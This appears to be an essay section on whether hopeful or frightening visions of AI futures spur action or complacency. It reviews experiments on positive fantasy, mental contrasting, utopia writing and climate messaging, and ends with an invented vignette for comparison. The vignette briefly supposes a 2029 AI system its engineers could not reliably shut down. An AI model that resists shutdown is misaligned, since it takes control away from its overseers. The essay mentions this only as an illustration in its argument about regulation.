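### Signs of advocacy

Advocacy is legitimate, and advocates are sometimes right, but advocacy misleads people when it looks like an open invitation to imagine the future. Readers can usually tell the two apart by checking a few things.

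Hopeful accounts of AI futures differ in how their makers treat objections. The Existential Hope program asked viewers what its film was missing, and criticism appeared under the program's announcement. Andreessen promised to explain to worried people that "their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright", which leaves them nothing to contribute. According to an encyclopedia article, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the essay with counterarguments, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter.

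Hopeful pictures of AI also differ in whether they could turn out to be wrong. The AI Pathways reports state the conditions their futures depend on, and forecasters can bet on their milestones. Andreessen's upward spiral of technology and markets never ends, so readers could never say that it had failed.

Funding is harder to check, because disclosure depends on the law as well as on the maker's honesty. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grant to the program. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's reporting, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. A picture with an undisclosed funder may still be accurate, but a viewer can't tell what its maker had reason to leave out.

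The clearest sign of political use is a demand that the hopeful picture doesn't support. A film about a cured disease shows, at best, that someone can imagine the cure. If it ends by asking viewers to oppose a bill, its makers should explain how the bill would prevent the cure, and if it ends by asking for a pause, they should explain what people would do with the time. Viewers can also ask the makers which limit on AI they would accept, or which they would drop, and what evidence would change their answer. Makers who want a discussion will usually have thought about these questions already.

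## Experiments on whether hopeful pictures lead to action or complacency

The complacency objection is that pictures of a good outcome, even those made honestly, weaken people's will to prevent a bad one. This could happen in two ways. A picture may convince people that the danger is small and effort is unnecessary. People may also enjoy imagining success so much that they relax as though they had already achieved it, even if they think the danger is as great as before.

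The rival claim is that frightening pictures paralyse people. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in Nautilus that doomsaying about AI "fosters decision paralysis, apathy, and resignation". She still wants people to give warnings, because she thinks today's AI threatens human agency and relationships. But she wants calls to action instead of doomsaying, based on visions of how people repair a broken world rather than how it ends. Her essay recommends ten books and offers no data. Researchers who study climate messages have had the same argument for years. *Can you picture it* (2025) reports that some fear threatening messages make people feel helpless, while others fear softer messages give people a false sense of security.

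Both sides could be right, because both concern how much difference people think their actions would make. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished two kinds of hope about the climate from two kinds of doubt. The percentages in the table are invented to show how the four attitudes differ.

| Attitude | What the person believes | Chance of a good outcome if nobody acts | Chance if people act |
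|---|---|---|---|
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | 90% | 90% |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate | 5% | 5% |
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 20% | 80% |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to do their part | 5% | 40% |

People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies. People with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less engaged. An optimist and a pessimist may therefore both do nothing because they think action would not change the result. But a survey cannot show whether these attitudes make people more willing to act or the other way round. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to see different pictures of the future and compare what they do.

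### Daydreams that lower energy

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied positive thinking since the 1980s. She distinguishes an expectation, a judgment that something is likely, from a fantasy, a pleasant image that people can enjoy however unlikely it is. In a 2002 paper with Doris Mayer, she followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who expected to succeed did better, but those with the most pleasant fantasies sent out fewer applications and were earning less two years later. In another study in the paper, students with a crush completed scenes in which the other person might or might not return their feelings. The more pleasant their thoughts were, the less likely they were to be in a relationship with that person five months later.

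In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) randomly assigned daydreams to American students in four experiments, to rule out explanations such as the possibility that shy people daydream more. In the first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading, usually rises when the body prepares for effort. It fell by 1.7 points in the women who imagined admiration and hardly changed in the others.

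In the second experiment, 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who imagined things going badly. In the third experiment, students who imagined a perfect week felt less energetic right afterwards than students who wrote down their thoughts about the week, and seven days later they reported having coped less well with it.

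The last experiment tested whether it matters how much people want what they imagine. Eighty students who had not eaten or drunk for four hours ate dry, salty crackers, and the experimenters then gave half of them water. Each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Among students who had been given water, imagining the A lowered blood pressure by seven points, and imagining the water lowered it by less than two. Among thirsty students, imagining the water lowered it by 4.5 points, and imagining the A made no difference on average. If the same is true of larger wishes, a film about the end of cancer might relax patients' families most, though they have the strongest reasons to demand better research.

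The effects were measurable, but several were only just statistically significant. Kappes and Oettingen call the effect on blood pressure in the shoe experiment rather small. The week-long experiment also has two weaknesses. Six of the 23 students who had imagined a perfect week never came back, compared with three of the 26 in the other group. The rest were asked, among other things, how the week compared with what they had imagined, and a normal week is bound to disappoint someone who has imagined a perfect one. None of the four experiments measured grades, hours of study or the quality of an essay.

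In 2013 Kappes, Oettingen and Eesha Sharma reported that people who daydreamed about an ideal solution to a crisis were less willing to help when asked for a lot of money or effort. When the request was small, the daydream made no difference. This fits a remark in the 2011 paper that positive images may even help with easy tasks, such as returning a postcard with the postage already paid. A hopeful film about AI might therefore attract newsletter subscribers but make people less willing to change careers.

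### Pairing the wish with its obstacle

Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, grant that positive fantasies make people feel happy and accomplished. Rather than giving up daydreaming, Oettingen recommends mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the wished-for future and then the present obstacle to it. A student might picture the relief of passing an exam, and then the evenings lost to their phone. Many versions add a plan in the form "if this happens, I will do that", a technique Peter Gollwitzer developed. The student might decide that if the phone rings after seven, they will leave it in the kitchen.

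In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005) found that mental contrasting ties people's commitment to a goal closely to their expectation of success, so people who think they can overcome the obstacle commit to the goal and others give it up. This is often useful for an individual, because giving up a hopeless goal saves effort for a better one. They found that mental contrasting also works with a feared future, which people contrast with something pleasant in the present that leads towards it. For example, a smoker could picture lung disease and then the pleasure of a cigarette after dinner.

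In 2021 Guoxia Wang and colleagues pooled 21 studies of mental contrasting combined with if-then plans. People who used the method did better at reaching their goals by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate benefit. Most of the goals were ones people could largely achieve by themselves, such as exercising more.

Mental contrasting helps only if people can do something about the obstacle, so it may work against the makers of hopeful pictures of AI. A citizen who imagines a future with safe AI and then considers the obstacles will soon think of rich companies and rival governments. If she decides that she can't affect them, the exercise should make her less committed than before.

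### Imagining an ideal society

Imagining a better society can affect people quite differently from imagining better luck for themselves. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Fernando, Burden and colleagues asked people online to spend a few minutes describing an ideal society. Participants then rated how much they wanted to do five things to change their own society, such as donating, volunteering and talking to friends and family about the need for change.

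In an experiment with 201 Americans, people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act, compared with 4.34 for a control group. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so the average person in the utopia group was more willing to act than roughly 63 percent of the control group. The utopia group was also less satisfied with society and less likely to consider it fair. There was no sign of escapism, meaning a wish to retreat into imaginary worlds, although in an earlier survey people who liked utopian thinking were also more drawn to escapism.

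The control group in this experiment wrote nothing, so the difference might have come from the effort of writing about society. In the next experiment, with 197 Americans, control groups wrote about either an ordinary day or society as it is. Describing a utopia still made people more willing to act than either task. Fernando and colleagues also varied the order in which people thought about the ideal and present societies. Those who described the ideal society first were more willing to act, while those who began with the present were no more willing than the control groups. Oettingen had found the same with personal goals. She thinks the imagined future has to come first so that people see the present as an obstacle to it.

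If this result holds, hopeful documentaries usually get the order wrong by starting with the world's problems and ending with a bright future. Participants in Elise Boulding's workshops on a world without weapons followed the better order, in which they imagined the peaceful world first and then worked back to the present. However, the finding needs replicating because each group had only about 40 people.

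Describing the utopia alone worked as well as describing both societies in the better order, which is surprising because Kappes and Oettingen would predict that a pleasant image on its own lowers effort. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who write about an ideal society spontaneously compare it with their own. This is plausible, because it is hard to write that everybody would have a home without thinking of people who don't have one. The daydreamers in the shoe experiment were told to imagine that everything about the shoes was wonderful, which left no room for such a comparison.

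The participants also invented their own utopias, whereas a film or essay presents someone else's. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020), by the same research group, compared two ready-made utopias, one green and one from science fiction. Its premise is that a utopia's content probably affects how much it motivates people. Participants thought the green society had good qualities beyond its ecology, including warmth. Most pictures of life with advanced AI are closer to the science fiction version, including the Foresight Institute's film set in 2035, which one viewer found lonely.

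### Good news and bad news about the climate

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of this progress would encourage people to do more. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about the pace of progress on emissions. Readers of the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distress and were less motivated to act than readers of the pessimistic one. Supporters of hopeful messages had predicted that optimism would make people feel more able to make a difference, but it did not.

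This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that reassurance makes people complacent, but it concerns a particular kind of hope. The optimistic message was about progress that had already happened, which can easily suggest that somebody is dealing with the problem. The summary of the results compares good news with bad news, so it shows that bad news motivated people more, not that good news motivated them less than no message would have. Emissions began to rise again in 2017, so anyone the good news had reassured would have relaxed too soon.

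*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, tested how frightening messages affected what people did as well as what they said. Its 59,440 participants in 63 countries each received one of eleven short messages or exercises, or a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations* as a control. They then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight pages.

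The "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to arouse negative emotions, raised willingness to share by 12.1 percent, the largest effect in the study. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. So the study gives some support to those who think fear moves people, for easy actions like sharing, and some to Vallor, for actions that take more effort.

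The messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes on one may simply have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting, but the one based on fear did not. Half of the participants completed all eight pages, which left little room for any message to improve on the control.

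One of the eleven messages offered hope through examples of people acting together successfully, including the effort that allowed the ozone layer to recover. It raised support for climate policy but didn't lead people to plant more trees. The message about falling emissions was also good news, but readers may conclude from it that the problem is solving itself, whereas the ozone example shows that people had to act to solve a problem.

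Neither side should be very confident in its predictions. In a related study, behavioural scientists and members of the public forecast how the interventions would affect Americans. The scientists predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

### The good future and the preventable bad one

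The most direct comparison of hopeful and frightening pictures comes from Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. In four of these, people imagined a scene from either a good future brought about by climate action or a bad one that action could have prevented. Within each group, half imagined themselves in the scene and half a fictional character. Everyone then rated how much more or less they intended to do twelve things, such as driving, donating and volunteering.

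People who imagined themselves in the preventable bad future increased their intentions to act more than any other group. The exercise made them angrier and more afraid, and it raised their sense of the risk. Imagining a fictional character in the same future also raised intentions, but by less. Neither version of the good future reliably raised intentions above those of the control group, although both showed the benefits of action. About 370 people did each exercise, many times more than in each group of the second utopia experiment.

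This result should concern anyone who makes hopeful films, but other hopeful exercises did work. People who listed ways in which greener habits would improve their own health, finances or happiness within six months intended to do more. So did people who chose one action, pictured doing it and planned for likely obstacles, an exercise that Sinclair and colleagues adapted from mental contrasting. In the second most effective exercise, people wrote a letter to a child they knew, to be opened in 2050, about what they were doing to leave a habitable planet. Writing it made them feel angry, hopeful and determined at the same time.

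The 63-country study also tested the same kind of letter. It raised support for climate policies more than any other intervention did, but it reduced the number of trees people planted.

### Headlines about AI

There is much less evidence about AI. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the harm it is doing now, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms.

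Hoes and Gilardi were testing a complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from today's problems. Their results partly answer the complacency objection, because they suggest that a message raising worry about one problem doesn't reduce worry about others. But the study measured concern, and the objection is about what people do. Someone who read the headlines about benefits might be just as worried as before but less inclined to write to a member of Congress, or less worried but equally likely to write. Applying the findings on fantasy, utopia and climate to AI therefore means assuming that people respond to AI in a similar way. That is a bigger assumption than usual, because most people have heard about climate change for decades and know several things they could do about it, whereas few could name anything useful to do about advanced AI.

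### Why the results differ

| Researchers | What people pictured or read | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappes and Oettingen | A perfect week, prize, grade or pair of shoes | Neutral or doubtful thoughts, or a less pressing wish | Blood pressure, self-rated energy | Less energy |
| Fernando and colleagues | Their own ideal society | No writing, or writing about present life | Stated willingness to act | More willingness |
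| Hornsey and Fielding | Good news about emissions | Bad news about emissions | Stated motivation | Less motivation |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Frightening climate message | Passage from a novel | Sharing, tree planting | More sharing, fewer trees |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Good future that follows from action | No exercise | Stated intentions | No reliable change |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people were picturing. Someone enjoying an imagined prize has nothing left to do, while someone making a plan is thinking about the next step and what might go wrong with it. Pictures of a better society fall somewhere between the two, depending on whether people compare the picture with the world around them. The participants who wrote their own utopias probably made that comparison, but a cinema audience might not, particularly if the film absorbs them.

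How an experiment measures action matters as much as which picture it shows. Ticking a box for "volunteering" takes almost no effort, and people often fail to do what they say they intend. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of only 0.36 in behaviour. If the utopia experiment followed the same ratio, its effect of 0.34 on willingness to act would become an effect of less than 0.2 on behaviour. The contrasting results for the letter to a child suggest that behaviour can also change in the wrong direction, though the two studies differed in other respects and the tree planters may have been short of time.

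Nearly all of these experiments also tested the effects of only a few minutes of thinking or reading, whereas Fred Polak's claim was about images that a whole society shares for generations. One short hopeful film may have no effect on somebody who has already seen dozens of films about murderous robots, but a thousand hopeful films over twenty years might have a large effect. A culture full of cheerful pictures might also make people complacent in a way that no single film would. A laboratory experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

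The research that comes closest to testing a whole culture found the opposite of what Polak would have expected. In 2014 Timur Sevincer, Oettingen and colleagues used a computer program to measure positive thinking about the future in the economic pages of *USA Today* during the financial crisis that began in 2007. The more of it the paper printed in a given week, the more the stock market fell over the following week and month. They also analysed American presidents' inaugural addresses since 1933 and found that the more positive an address was about the future, the worse output and employment did during the term that followed. But there are only about twenty such addresses, and a president may sound more hopeful when he can already see trouble ahead. Polak's own evidence had the same problem of separating cause from effect.

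### What a vision should contain

The experiments tentatively support some advice for people who write hopeful visions. A vision should show the good future before the present obstacle and make clear that this future might not arrive. It should show that people brought the good future about, as in the ozone story, so that readers don't assume progress will continue without them. It should also name one thing a reader could do, and say what to do if the obvious difficulty arises.

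An invented passage can show what this changes. The first version resembles many hopeful descriptions of life with AI.

> It is 2035, and Joan is planting beans. Two years ago a program at the county hospital found her cancer before she felt ill, and now she is well. Hardly anyone in town dies young any more. Electricity costs almost nothing, and Joan works two days a week because she likes the company. People used to be afraid of AI, though she can't quite remember why.

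In this passage, cheap electricity and good medicine arrive without anyone's effort, and the last two sentences suggest that the fears were silly. The passage resembles both the exercise in which students imagined a perfect week and the message that emissions had stopped growing. The rewritten version keeps Joan's recovery and adds what had to happen first. Its inspection bill is invented too.

> It is 2035, and Joan is planting beans. Two years ago a program at the county hospital found her cancer before she felt ill, and she is well. The company that makes the program almost didn't survive to sell it. In 2029 it was about to release a far more powerful system that its own engineers could not reliably shut down. A state inspector refused permission. The engineers needed fourteen months to fix the fault, and Joan remembers how angry people were about the wait. Today no inspector has the power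 to refuse, and companies decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to release. The inspection bill is nine votes short in the state senate, and your senator hasn't said how she will vote. Her office is open on Friday mornings. If an assistant tells you she is still studying the bill, you can ask which part worries her and say you will come back in two weeks.

This version still begins with the future and makes it just as attractive, but that future now depends on a decision that could have gone the other way. The second paragraph states the obstacle in the present. The visit to the senator's office is small enough that readers can expect to manage it, which matters because mental contrasting weakens commitment when people think they will fail. The last sentence is an if-then plan of the kind Gollwitzer developed.

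The new version is more than twice as long, so a reader may stop before reaching the senator. It also reads more like a campaign leaflet than a daydream, which some people who enjoyed the beans will resent. An accelerationist could use the same method to write an equally effective passage in which Joan's cancer goes undetected because a regulator kept the program out of her hospital for six years, and end by asking readers to go to the same office and ask for a vote against the bill. If the experiments are a good guide, the passage makes readers more likely to act, but it doesn't settle which side is right about the bill.

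Nobody has tested the rewritten passage, and its parts might not work together. A test would need a real bill and three groups, with one reading the first version, one the second and one something unrelated. Researchers should count how many people write to their senator over the next month, because there is already plenty of evidence on intentions. If 2 percent of readers wrote after the first version and 3 percent after the second, each group would need about 3,800 people for a good chance of detecting the difference. With 400 in each group, the expected difference would be four letters, which could easily be due to chance.
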